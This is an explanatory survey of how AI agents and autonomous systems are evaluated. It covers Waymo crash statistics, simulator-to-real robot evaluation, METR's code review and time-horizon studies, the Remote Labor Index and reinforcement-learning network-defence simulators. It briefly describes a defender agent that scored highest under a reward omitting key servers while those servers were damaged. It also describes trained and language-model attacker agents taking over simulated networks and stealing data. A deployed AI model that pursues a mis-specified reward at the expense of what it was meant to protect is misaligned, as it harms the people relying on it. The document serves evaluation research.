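Showing that driverless cars reduce the death rate by 5% would take 215 billion miles of driving. A larger improvement takes fewer miles to detect. By the same formula, showing that the cars halve the death rate would take roughly 1.1 billion miles, though the approximation is poor with so few deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

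### What the driving record can show so far

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reported in late October that Waymo's autonomous total had passed 300 million. Waymo collected much of this mileage while running a public taxi service, so much of the evidence came after the decision to let the cars carry passengers.

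The mileage is large enough to compare injury rates. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), its largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Both differences are statistically significant.

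Waymo's crash counts come from reports that US law requires, so outsiders can check them. Teoh and colleagues did so for 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Because driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contact, while people often don't report real crashes, the three researchers read the accounts of nearly 1,000 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes for driverless Waymo cars, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The researchers warn that grading incidents by reading every account won't remain practical as fleets grow.

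Small counts still leave some crash rates uncertain. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, which put their rate 19% above the human one, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. Fatal crashes are even rarer. The human drivers in the study were involved in 4,895 over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but drivers with the average human rate would also have none in 50 million miles about a third of the time.

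Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. It has passed 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if there have been no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one death in a September 2025 crash, in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was struck by another car. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts every road death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one, which raises the distance required for the same claim to about 435 million miles.

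The choice of human benchmark can matter more than the statistical error. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27 in their IIHS study. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported crashes, whereas the IIHS figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on both benchmarks, by 90% and 76%, but a safety advantage of 20% could disappear under a different benchmark.

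The results also don't necessarily apply to other conditions. They exclude freeways, and Waymo says that its current cities have no appreciable snow. They also cover only one company, because most of its competitors don't publish enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimated that the whole US industry had driven about 300 million miles by the end of 2025, but had to extrapolate from Waymo's share. The record is therefore strong evidence about conditions like those already driven in, but much weaker evidence about new ones.

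### When trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that runs are independent and have the same chance of success. This is often untrue on real systems, which usually makes a test look more precise than it is.

One reason is that the agent or its surroundings change during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without changing its name or telling users. The agent may therefore change during a comparison lasting 73 days. Waymo has a similar problem on a larger scale. It combines miles from successive versions of its software and hardware because the total for each version would be too small for firm conclusions. The combined figure describes the fleet's record but can't confirm that the latest version is as safe as the earlier ones. Waymo evaluates each new version separately before release.

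Runs can also share a fault, in which case adding more makes the result more precise without correcting the error. One of the scaffolds that Kapoor and colleagues used for airline tasks leaked test data to the agent. They discovered the leak only after paying for the runs, and had to discard that scaffold's results.

Repeated attempts at one task are a milder case of the same problem, because a task that defeats an agent once will probably defeat it again. If a tester makes $k$ attempts at each task and the results within a task have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ runs provide about as much information as

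$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, has 89 tasks and gives each agent five attempts at each, or 445 runs. If the correlation were 0.5, those runs would be worth about 148 independent ones for predicting success on other tasks of the same kind. New environments therefore usually add more information than further repeats, although they also cost more to build.

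On a network, an agent's actions can change the next trial. An attacker that crashes a service or changes a password leaves the network different for the next agent, and a defender that blocks an address may make the next attack easier to stop. If agent A always goes first, agent B's results depend partly on what A did to the network. A full reset between runs prevents this but takes more time. Where a reset is impossible, as on a live system, testers can run the agents in random order and leave gaps between runs. Random ordering keeps gradual changes from consistently favouring one agent, but it can't remove the effects that one run has on the next.

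## How well cheap tests predict real performance

Real trials are slow and expensive, so testers would like to run thousands of cheap ones instead. They can check whether a cheap test is a good substitute by running the same agents in both the cheap test and real trials, then comparing the results. Robotics has some of the clearest evidence of this kind, because a laboratory can copy a table and a few objects into a simulator and start the real and simulated robots from the same position. In software and office work, the agent often does the real task, and the test is cheap because a program checks the work instead of the person who would have to use it.

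### Correct rankings and correct rates

In a paired comparison, testers run several agents on the real task, then in a simulator with the same starting conditions and definition of success. This gives each agent, which robotics papers usually call a policy, a real success rate and a simulated one. Here are invented results for four policies and two simulators.

| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
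|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Policy B | 60% | 72% | 30% |
| Policy C | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| Policy D | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Average error | | 7 points | 23 points |
| Correlation with real rates | | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 6 points | 0 |

The correlation (Pearson's $r$) is 1 when the simulated and real rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, concerns only the order. For each policy $i$, it takes the worst mistake the simulator makes in ordering $i$ against any other policy $j$, measured by the real difference between the two, and then averages over all $N$ policies:

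$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,|R_i - R_j|\cdot v_{ij}$$

Here $R$ is the real success rate, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise.

Simulator X has the smaller average error, but someone using it to choose a policy would pick B, the worst of the three good ones. Its correlation is high only because it correctly shows that A hardly works. Simulator Y leads to the right choice, but its rates for the three good policies are all 30 points too low, which would badly mislead anyone who needs to know whether D is reliable enough to use.

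### Robots in simulated copies of real rooms

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, an influential early attempt to use simulation to predict how robots perform in reality. It simulates two setups that many laboratories already used, Google's robot and the WidowX arm. Its developers adjusted the simulated robot and camera until the edges of fixed objects, such as cabinets, roughly lined up with real footage. One of the simulations runs at seven times real speed on a consumer graphics card, computing 3,500 steps per second when 500 steps represent one second of real time.

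Aligning each scene by hand limits how many places a test can cover. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) instead distributed real trials across seven academic institutions, where evaluators with the same type of robot ran pairs of policies on varied tasks without knowing which policy was which. The study ranked seven policies using more than 600 of these paired episodes. The setups change too often for anyone to repeat a trial exactly, but simulator developers can check their results against the ranking.

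*PolaRiS* (2025) turns short videos of real rooms into simulated ones, and reports a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena's scores. Before the test, it trains each policy a little more on a mixture of 10% simulated and 90% real examples, which takes less than 25 minutes and uses none of the test scenes. This helps the policy handle the look of simulated images, but it also means that the policy tested in the simulator differs slightly from the one that ran on the real robots. *SimFoundry* (2026) skips this step and reports an average correlation of 0.911, with an MMRV of 0.018, or less than two percentage points. Giving credit for completed parts of a task raised its correlation from 0.90 to 0.95.

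Another approach replaces the hand-written physics with a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will show after each movement. *RoboWorld* (2026) used such a network to replay RoboArena's tasks with eight policies, which took 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor. In one example, a policy that picked up the wrong object in reality did the same in the simulation. The simulated ranking of the policies matched the real one more closely with more trials.

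Success rates are much harder to reproduce in simulation than rankings. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies in nine combinations of scene and task. The simulator correctly identified the better policy in eight of them, which would happen only 2% of the time by chance, but its success rates were wrong by an average of 31 percentage points. Similarly, the simulator in *DREAM* (2026) underestimated how often policies of three different designs would succeed, but preserved how they compared with one another.

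A simulator can give wrong results because its images or its physics are inaccurate. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) separated the two causes by recording the commands sent to a real robot and replaying them in the simulator. The images could not influence the robot's behaviour during replay, so any difference in outcome came from the physics. The replays covered 320 attempts at packing a toy into a box, along with attempts at two other tasks. In the toy task, real failures became successes in the simulator more often than real successes became failures, probably because the simulator simplified contact and friction.

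Some of the high correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear. With only seven policies, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.99. And as with simulator X, one very weak policy can produce most of the correlation. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an example with seven RoboArena policies and a learned simulator called Ctrl-World. The correlation was high when the policy PG-Bin was included, but the simulator gave little help in ranking the other six. A separate set of 20 real trials per policy didn't rank those six well either, so the simulator wasn't the only problem. The six policies probably performed too similarly for such small tests to separate them.

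*AnyRank* also draws on a large study by Toyota Research Institute, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which compared training one policy on many tasks with training a separate policy for each. Toyota's researchers ran trials in simulation and on real robots, in random order and without the evaluators knowing which policy was running. They found that training on many tasks made policies more successful and more robust. The tasks that *AnyRank* reuses have 50 real trials per policy and task. *AnyRank* concludes from both the Toyota and RoboArena data that current simulators only weakly predict real performance when starting conditions vary widely.

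This is hard to reconcile with PolaRiS's 0.98, though the two results come from different tests. PolaRiS adapts the policies to the simulator and compares overall scores, which average out many errors on individual tasks. Ranking similar policies on a single task is harder, and closer to the decision a developer usually faces. *ScaleEvals* (2026) treats simulators as useful proxies but aims to make real trials cheaper. Its robots start each attempt with the objects where the last one left them, while software gives the next instruction and grades the result.

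### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A simulator with the wrong success rate can still save real trials if testers measure its error. They run many simulations, repeat a small random sample of them on the real robot, and add the average difference:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{simulated mean} + \text{mean paired difference (real minus simulated)}$$

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 40 paired runs, the real robot fails 8 times where the simulation succeeds, and the two agree on the other 32. The mean difference is −8/40, or −20 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 60%.

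The uncertainty has two sources. Scoring each difference as −1 or 0 gives a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the simulated results also have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{40} + \frac{0.16}{1000}} \approx 0.065$$

or about 6.5 points. The 40 real runs alone would also give 60%, but with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/40}$, or 7.7 points. The simulations have made 40 real runs about as informative as 58. Further simulations would hardly help, since even a million of them would leave a standard error of 6.3 points from the paired runs.

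The method gives no gain when the simulator fails on different runs from the real robot. The second column below has the same success rates as the first, but its simulator is much worse at predicting which real runs will succeed.

| Outcome of 40 paired runs | Closely related failures | Mostly unrelated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 24 | 20 |
| Only the simulation succeeds | 8 | 12 |
| Only the real robot succeeds | 0 | 4 |
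| Both fail | 8 | 4 |
| Corrected estimate | 60% | 60% |
| Standard error with simulations | 6.5 points | 9.6 points |
| Standard error from real runs alone | 7.7 points | 7.7 points |

In the second case, testers would do better to ignore the simulations. A more flexible version of the method gives the simulated results a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well they predict the real ones. With the best weight, a large sample and unlimited simulation, the share of real trials saved is the square of the correlation between paired real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of real trials, and one of 0.3 saves 9%.

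Savings in practice are smaller. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) tested this approach on robots that pick up various objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.72 in one experiment and 0.59 in another, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by around 20% to 25%. The method's intervals are conservative because they are designed to hold for small samples.

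The 40 paired runs must also represent the conditions the estimate covers. A correction measured in one kitchen may be wrong in another, or for a different policy in the same kitchen. Small samples miss rare disagreements. If all 40 pairs agreed, the formula would give a standard error of 1.3 points, but by the rule of three the real robot could still disagree with the simulator in up to 7.5% of runs.

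### Code that passes the tests

A coding benchmark runs the agent's code against automated tests, which usually costs very little. The real standard is whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. To accept it, they have to read it, check that it fits the rest of the code, and be willing to look after it for years.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, passed the automated tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions in detail, including four that had passed. None was ready to merge into the project without further changes. All four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation.

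The code still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a solution that had passed the tests, compared with 1.3 hours for people to do the original tasks. This is a rough estimate by METR's staff, not the maintainers.

In a larger follow-up in March 2026, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 solutions by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Because human review is therefore inconsistent too, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

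After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still about 24 points below the automated score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions had poor style, but others broke other code or failed to fix the original problem.

METR cautions that the agents had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a reviewer's comments. It thinks that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. The maintainers' scores also appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but this result is weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

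### Time horizons and work that is hard to score

METR is better known for measuring how long a task AI can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It is calculated like this:

1. METR times skilled people on each task.
2. The model attempts the same tasks.
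3. A curve fitted to the results shows how the chance of success falls as the human time rises.
4. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. A stricter version uses 80%.

A ten-hour horizon applies to tasks like those in the test. It doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours, or that it can do everything a person does in that time. The test also has few long tasks. After METR's January 2026 revision, 31 of the 228 tasks last at least eight hours, up from 14.

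By November 2026, METR needed harder tasks again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The models usually matched or beat skilled people on the coding and optimisation tasks that METR gave to both.

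Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also covers tasks without an automatic score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. But METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. In another task, models did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this type of work to remain difficult to establish.

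The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

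METR's tasks also differ from real work in ways that METR itself lists and that Witkin cites in *Against the METR graph*. The original tasks are all scored automatically and involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes heavily. The horizon alone therefore can't show how often a model would succeed in an actual job. Witkin goes further, concluding that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That is too strong, since a model that can't complete any long programming task is unlikely to replace a programmer.

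Data from AI companies suggests that models do much worse on real work than on tests. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its models do less well on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. He estimated about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from general capability scores gave task lengths 33 and 41 times as long.

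Part of that gap comes from how human time is measured. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. Even a full tenfold correction would leave the horizons three to four times too long. The comparison also relies on estimated horizons rather than direct tests of the same models by METR.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total according to The Decoder, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The agent's score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good.

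When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

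Better models account for only part of the early rise. For the 15.8% result, the testers also used a stronger scaffold, in which a second agent criticised the work and the first revised it. Each project could take up to 24 hours and cost up to $150.

Because human grading is expensive, the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers adjusted the judge until its average acceptance rate for four older models was close to the human graders' 3.3%, and then used it to grade work by two newer models.

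| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, but the judge greatly overrated the newer models. Like many of the robot simulators, it was much better at ranking than at estimating rates. The adjustment to its scores failed when the agents changed, so testers who correct scores from a cheap test should use real results from the agent they are testing. A judge can also be misled by how a result is presented. For example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. To notice this, the judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it.

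The index's results also conflict with an assumption behind time horizons, that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. On these projects, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person needed increased. A model might take minutes to produce digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music. A time horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't predict which freelance projects an agent will complete.

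### Whether the gap is closing

This evidence supports the view that agents do worse on real work than on tests. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 still did worse work than the professional on 59% of freelance projects, while the best models scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. An employer who treated a high benchmark score as the success rate on real work would greatly overestimate how often the agent would succeed.

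But a large gap can close quickly. Fable 5.2 scored more than 16 times the 2.5% that had been the best result 13 months earlier. METR's finding about rejected code may also be out of date, since nobody has repeated the study with current models.

The disagreement is mainly about how fast agents are improving on real tasks. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as they do on METR's tests, they would reach today's test level in about 18 months. Naam argues, based on OpenAI's data from June to October 2026, that they are growing much more slowly. But employees may give agents harder and vaguer tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress in that data. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by keeping the projects the same, but it covers only work that a client can describe in a single set of instructions.

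Measuring how AI affects people's actual work is also getting harder. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they used AI, even though models could already solve around half of SWE-bench Verified. METR wrote in its February 2026 progress report that this experiment has become difficult to repeat because many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer shows how much AI helps.

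## What network simulators leave out, and how trained agents fare on unseen networks

Robotics laboratories can check a simulator by running the same policies on a real robot, but researchers who train agents to defend computer networks rarely run them on real systems. Most train and test in a simulator, and many test on the same network they trained on. In a few recent experiments, researchers changed the network or moved the agents onto real software, and the agents often did much worse.

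### A typical simulator

CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, has become a standard simulator for this work. The Technical Cooperation Programme, a defence research partnership of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, uses it for its public defence competitions, the CAGE challenges. Researchers most often use the version from the second challenge, CAGE 2. Sandoval, Symes Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, describe how it works. Its 13 machines sit in three subnets, which are sections of a network whose machines can reach one another directly. Three parties act on them:

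- The attacker follows a script. It starts with full control of one user machine, and the defender can never remove it from there. In the version that Sandoval and colleagues used, it takes over every machine in one subnet before moving to the next, until it reaches the operational server and can disrupt it.
- The simulated users generate harmless activity, so the defender can't assume that everything it detects is an attack.
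- The defender is the agent in training, and it takes one action per turn. It can analyse a machine, remove malicious software, restore the machine from a clean copy or set up one of seven kinds of decoy. It can also monitor the whole network or do nothing.

The defender's best possible score is zero. On each turn it loses 0.1 points for every user machine the attacker has broken into and 1 point for every server. It loses 10 points if the attacker disrupts the operational server. It also loses 1 point for restoring a machine, because that interrupts people's work. If the attacker holds three user machines and one server for ten turns, the defender loses 10 × (0.3 + 1) = 13 points. Restoring the server after two turns cuts the loss to 6 points. Restoring a user machine saves only 0.1 points per turn, so it takes ten turns to make up for the 1-point penalty, unless the attacker would have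 used that machine to reach something more valuable.

In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) extended CAGE 2 to networks of several sizes and trained separate agents for each size. The defender chooses from 178 actions on a network of 16 machines and from 673 on a network of 61.

The developers of Cyberwheel, a newer simulator, first tried to extend CAGE 2 but gave up. Their reasons included the missing emulator, a network layout that was hard to change, and an inadequate attacker.

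### Two sources of the sim-to-real gap

Twenty-five specialists from universities, companies and governments met online in November 2025 to discuss what makes a good simulator for network defence. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) used the discussions to divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including its machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap arises when designers turn network defence into a problem that a reinforcement-learning agent can process, with time steps, observations, actions and a reward. Training on a perfect copy of the network would remove the virtualisation gap but leave the modelling gap.

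Even a single simulated machine can differ from a real one, because it usually does nothing unless a rule triggers an action. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test on real software, security events occurred even when nobody was using or attacking the network. Most came from ordinary Windows processes, such as the built-in antivirus program. A defender trained on simulated machines without this background activity could mistake it for an attack.

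Simulators may leave out users or model them unrealistically. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent trained without simulated users may learn to protect the network by disrupting legitimate work. The mix of normal traffic also matters. In *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to detect attacks in traffic from an emulated network. It caught nearly all attacks in traffic like its training data, but performance collapsed after small changes in the mix of network protocols. This system only detects attacks, but a defending agent that relied on its alerts would also fail.

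A scripted attacker may be too predictable. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and several defenders in the same simulator, then ran the defenders against that attacker. The defenders did significantly worse than they had against scripted attackers.

Simulators often model time inaccurately, because events on a real network don't happen in turns. In CAGE Challenge 4, the most recent of the series, restoring a machine takes five time steps. If the agent chooses another action during that time, the simulator silently replaces it with a null action. Dudman and Bull realised that their agents would then learn from the apparent results of actions that never happened. They solved this by withholding new observations until the current action was finished.

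Simulators can give a defending agent information that no real defender has, which Hicks and colleagues call "magic" observations. Yawning Titan, for example, directly shows the defender which machines the attacker has compromised. On a real network, the agent would have to work from alerts, which can be false, late or missing.

Actions can have side effects that the simulator leaves out. In an early version of their test, Nyberg and colleagues gave the defender a command that cut a machine off from all other subnets. The command also stopped the machine from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it.

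The reward may leave out something that matters. Mujtaba and colleagues showed this by deliberately excluding the database, authentication and web servers from the CAGE 2 reward. The agent trained on this reward scored highest of the defenders they compared, but the excluded servers suffered about as much damage as they did under an agent that only watched. Hicks and colleagues therefore recommend reporting what happened on the network alongside the score, such as which machines the attacker reached and how often.

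In *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, McFadden and colleagues identify 11 recurring pitfalls. Some of the trouble comes from the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning, which assumes that the environment follows fixed rules and that the agent can see its full state. But in security, attackers change their methods, systems change over time and the defender sees only part of what is going on.

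### New addresses on an unchanged network

Some agents fail after a change that would hardly bother a person. Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, using NetSecGame, a simulator in which an attacker must discover the network as it goes. The attacker starts on a random office machine and faces no defender. It has 100 steps to get into the server subnet, find the server holding the target data, take control of it and send the data to the internet.

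Ondřej and colleagues made six versions of the network that differed only in their IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines. The machines, services, firewall rules and goal stayed the same. They trained agents on five versions and tested them on the sixth.

| Attacker | What it bases its choices on | Training episodes | Success on the new addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing; it picks any valid action | None | 6% |
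| Standard reinforcement learning (two versions) | 12 numbers describing each possible action | 5,000 | 2% and 3% |
| Reinforcement learning with a text encoder | The full network description, including addresses | Not reported | 0% |
| Fast adaptation (Reptile) | The same 12 numbers, plus practice on the new network | 100,000 | 3% |
| Fast adaptation (MAML) | The same 12 numbers, plus practice on the new network | 100,000 | 40% |
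| Abstraction | Descriptions of machines instead of addresses | 331,000 | 66% |
| Language model with smaller models choosing the action | A written analysis by the language model | Trained on records of the language-model agent | 52% |
| Language-model agent | A written description of the network | None | 95% |

The agent with the text encoder treated familiar situations as new when only the addresses changed. The encoder turns a description of the network into a list of numbers, and descriptions that differed only in their addresses produced very different lists. It is unclear how much this reduced performance, because the paper gives the agent's success rate on the training networks as 100% in one place and zero in another.

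However, memorised addresses can't explain every failure, because the standard reinforcement-learning agents received no addresses, only facts such as how many services a machine was running. When Ondřej and colleagues trained and tested these agents on a single version, the agents succeeded in 25% and 35% of episodes. On new addresses they did worse than random. They had never learned the task well, so their results are weak evidence of how a competent agent of the same design would generalise.

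The abstraction agent was the most successful of the agents that learned by trial and error. Before each decision, a program replaces each address with a description, such as "a machine with a particular port open". The agent chooses an action using these descriptions, and the program then replaces the description with a real address. If several machines fit the description, the program usually picks one at random, which wastes steps. A successful attack took this agent about 50 steps on average, compared with 28 for the language-model agent.

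MAML's 40% isn't directly comparable with the other results, because MAML practised on the new network for 150 episodes before the test. Few real attackers could fail that often without somebody noticing.

The language-model agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and succeeded in 250 of 263 episodes without any training on the game. It could work out a sensible next step from what it had found so far, whatever the addresses were. Twelve of its 13 failures came from repeated invalid actions. It needs far more computation per decision than the smaller agents.

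The results come from one set of new addresses on one small network. They are good evidence that a trained agent can depend on details that don't matter, but they don't show how any of these agents would handle different services, a different layout or an active defender.

### Different sizes and different simulators

Dudman and Bull designed their defender, TERLA, to work on networks of any size. It turns the alerts into a graph of the network, then compresses the graph into 70 numbers, however many machines there are. The agent uses these numbers to choose one of five general actions, such as restoring the most compromised machine. A fixed rule then identifies that machine from the alerts, so the list of actions stays the same length when the network grows.

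TERLA was tested in CAGE Challenge 4, in which five defenders protect different parts of a network. Four of them each have a subnet with up to 16 machines, and the fifth has three such subnets. The number of active machines varies between episodes. Over 100 episodes of 500 steps, doing nothing scored an average of −6,650 and random actions averaged −5,150. Standard agents, each trained for its own part of the network, averaged −2,825, and TERLA agents trained in the same way averaged −2,773. A single TERLA agent, trained on all five parts and then copied into each, had the best average, at −2,048.

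This is good evidence that one agent can handle several network sizes without losing performance, and that the variety may even help it learn. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar networks, because the agent trained on the same five parts it later defended. Dudman and Bull report how much scores varied between episodes but not between repeated training runs, which can also differ. The best competition entries, which used hand-written rules or kept track of past observations, scored higher than their agents.

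Sandoval and colleagues tested their graph-based agent on networks of other sizes. It performed about as well as agents trained for those sizes, but the networks all had the same arrangement of subnets.

A harder test is to move an agent into a simulator that other people wrote. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained an attacker in Cyberwheel and moved it to NetSecGame without retraining. The two simulators represent networks and actions differently, so the researchers wrote a translation based on the usual stages of an attack, from scanning the network to stealing data. The attacker won 99.1% of episodes in Cyberwheel and 47.4% in NetSecGame, where a random attacker won 0.2%. The task in NetSecGame is harder, so differences between the simulators don't account for the whole drop.

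Saika and colleagues then added a neural network that makes observations from the two simulators look alike. They report that this reduced the gap in the attacker's win rate by 70%, from 51.7 percentage points to 15.3. But with this addition the attacker won 60.5% of episodes in Cyberwheel and 45.2% in NetSecGame, so the gap shrank only because the attacker got worse in the simulator it had trained in.

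The same method did help with a third simulator, CyberBattleSim, where the translated attacker won none of its episodes without the extra neural network and all 20 with it. Twenty wins on one computer network are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%, but even that would be a large improvement.

### A trained defender on real software

The study by Nyberg and colleagues, from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, goes further than any of these experiments. They trained defenders in a simulator, then tested them on real software in Crate, the agency's cyber range. Their network had 37 virtual machines in four subnets and imitated the systems an organisation might use to track maintenance, buy spare parts and pay salaries. The earlier studies of this kind that they found used networks of fewer than ten machines.

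In each two-hour episode, an automated attack tool called Lore tried to take over machines. Every 30 seconds the defender received any new alerts and could shut down one machine, block one machine's traffic to other subnets, or wait. In some episodes, simulated users sent emails, opened files and logged in to other machines. Nyberg and colleagues set Lore up in two ways. The guided attacker targeted only machines on the fastest route to the payroll server. The exploratory attacker chose its targets more randomly and had more methods available.

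The defender's score is the total penalty for the attack and for its own actions. The people who designed the network's functions rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The payroll server is rated 2, 5 and 5. While the attacker controls it, the defender loses 2 + 5 = 7 points per 30-second step. The penalty for shutting it down is 5 points per step, and the penalty for blocking its traffic is half that. The defender cannot switch a machine back on, so shutting down the payroll server at the start of an episode loses it 5 × 240 = 1,200 points. Three early mistakes of this kind would lose it more points than the guided attacker's unopposed attack.

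Training on the range itself would have been far too slow. The agents trained on 2 million simulated steps. At 30 seconds a step on one range, that would take

$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 30\ \text{seconds} = 60{,}000{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 694\ \text{days}$$

The range also needed half an hour to settle after each reset, which would bring the total to about 868 days. The evaluation was small enough to run in real time. Its 134 episodes, about 30 per agent, took roughly two weeks of machine time, including the half-hour waits.

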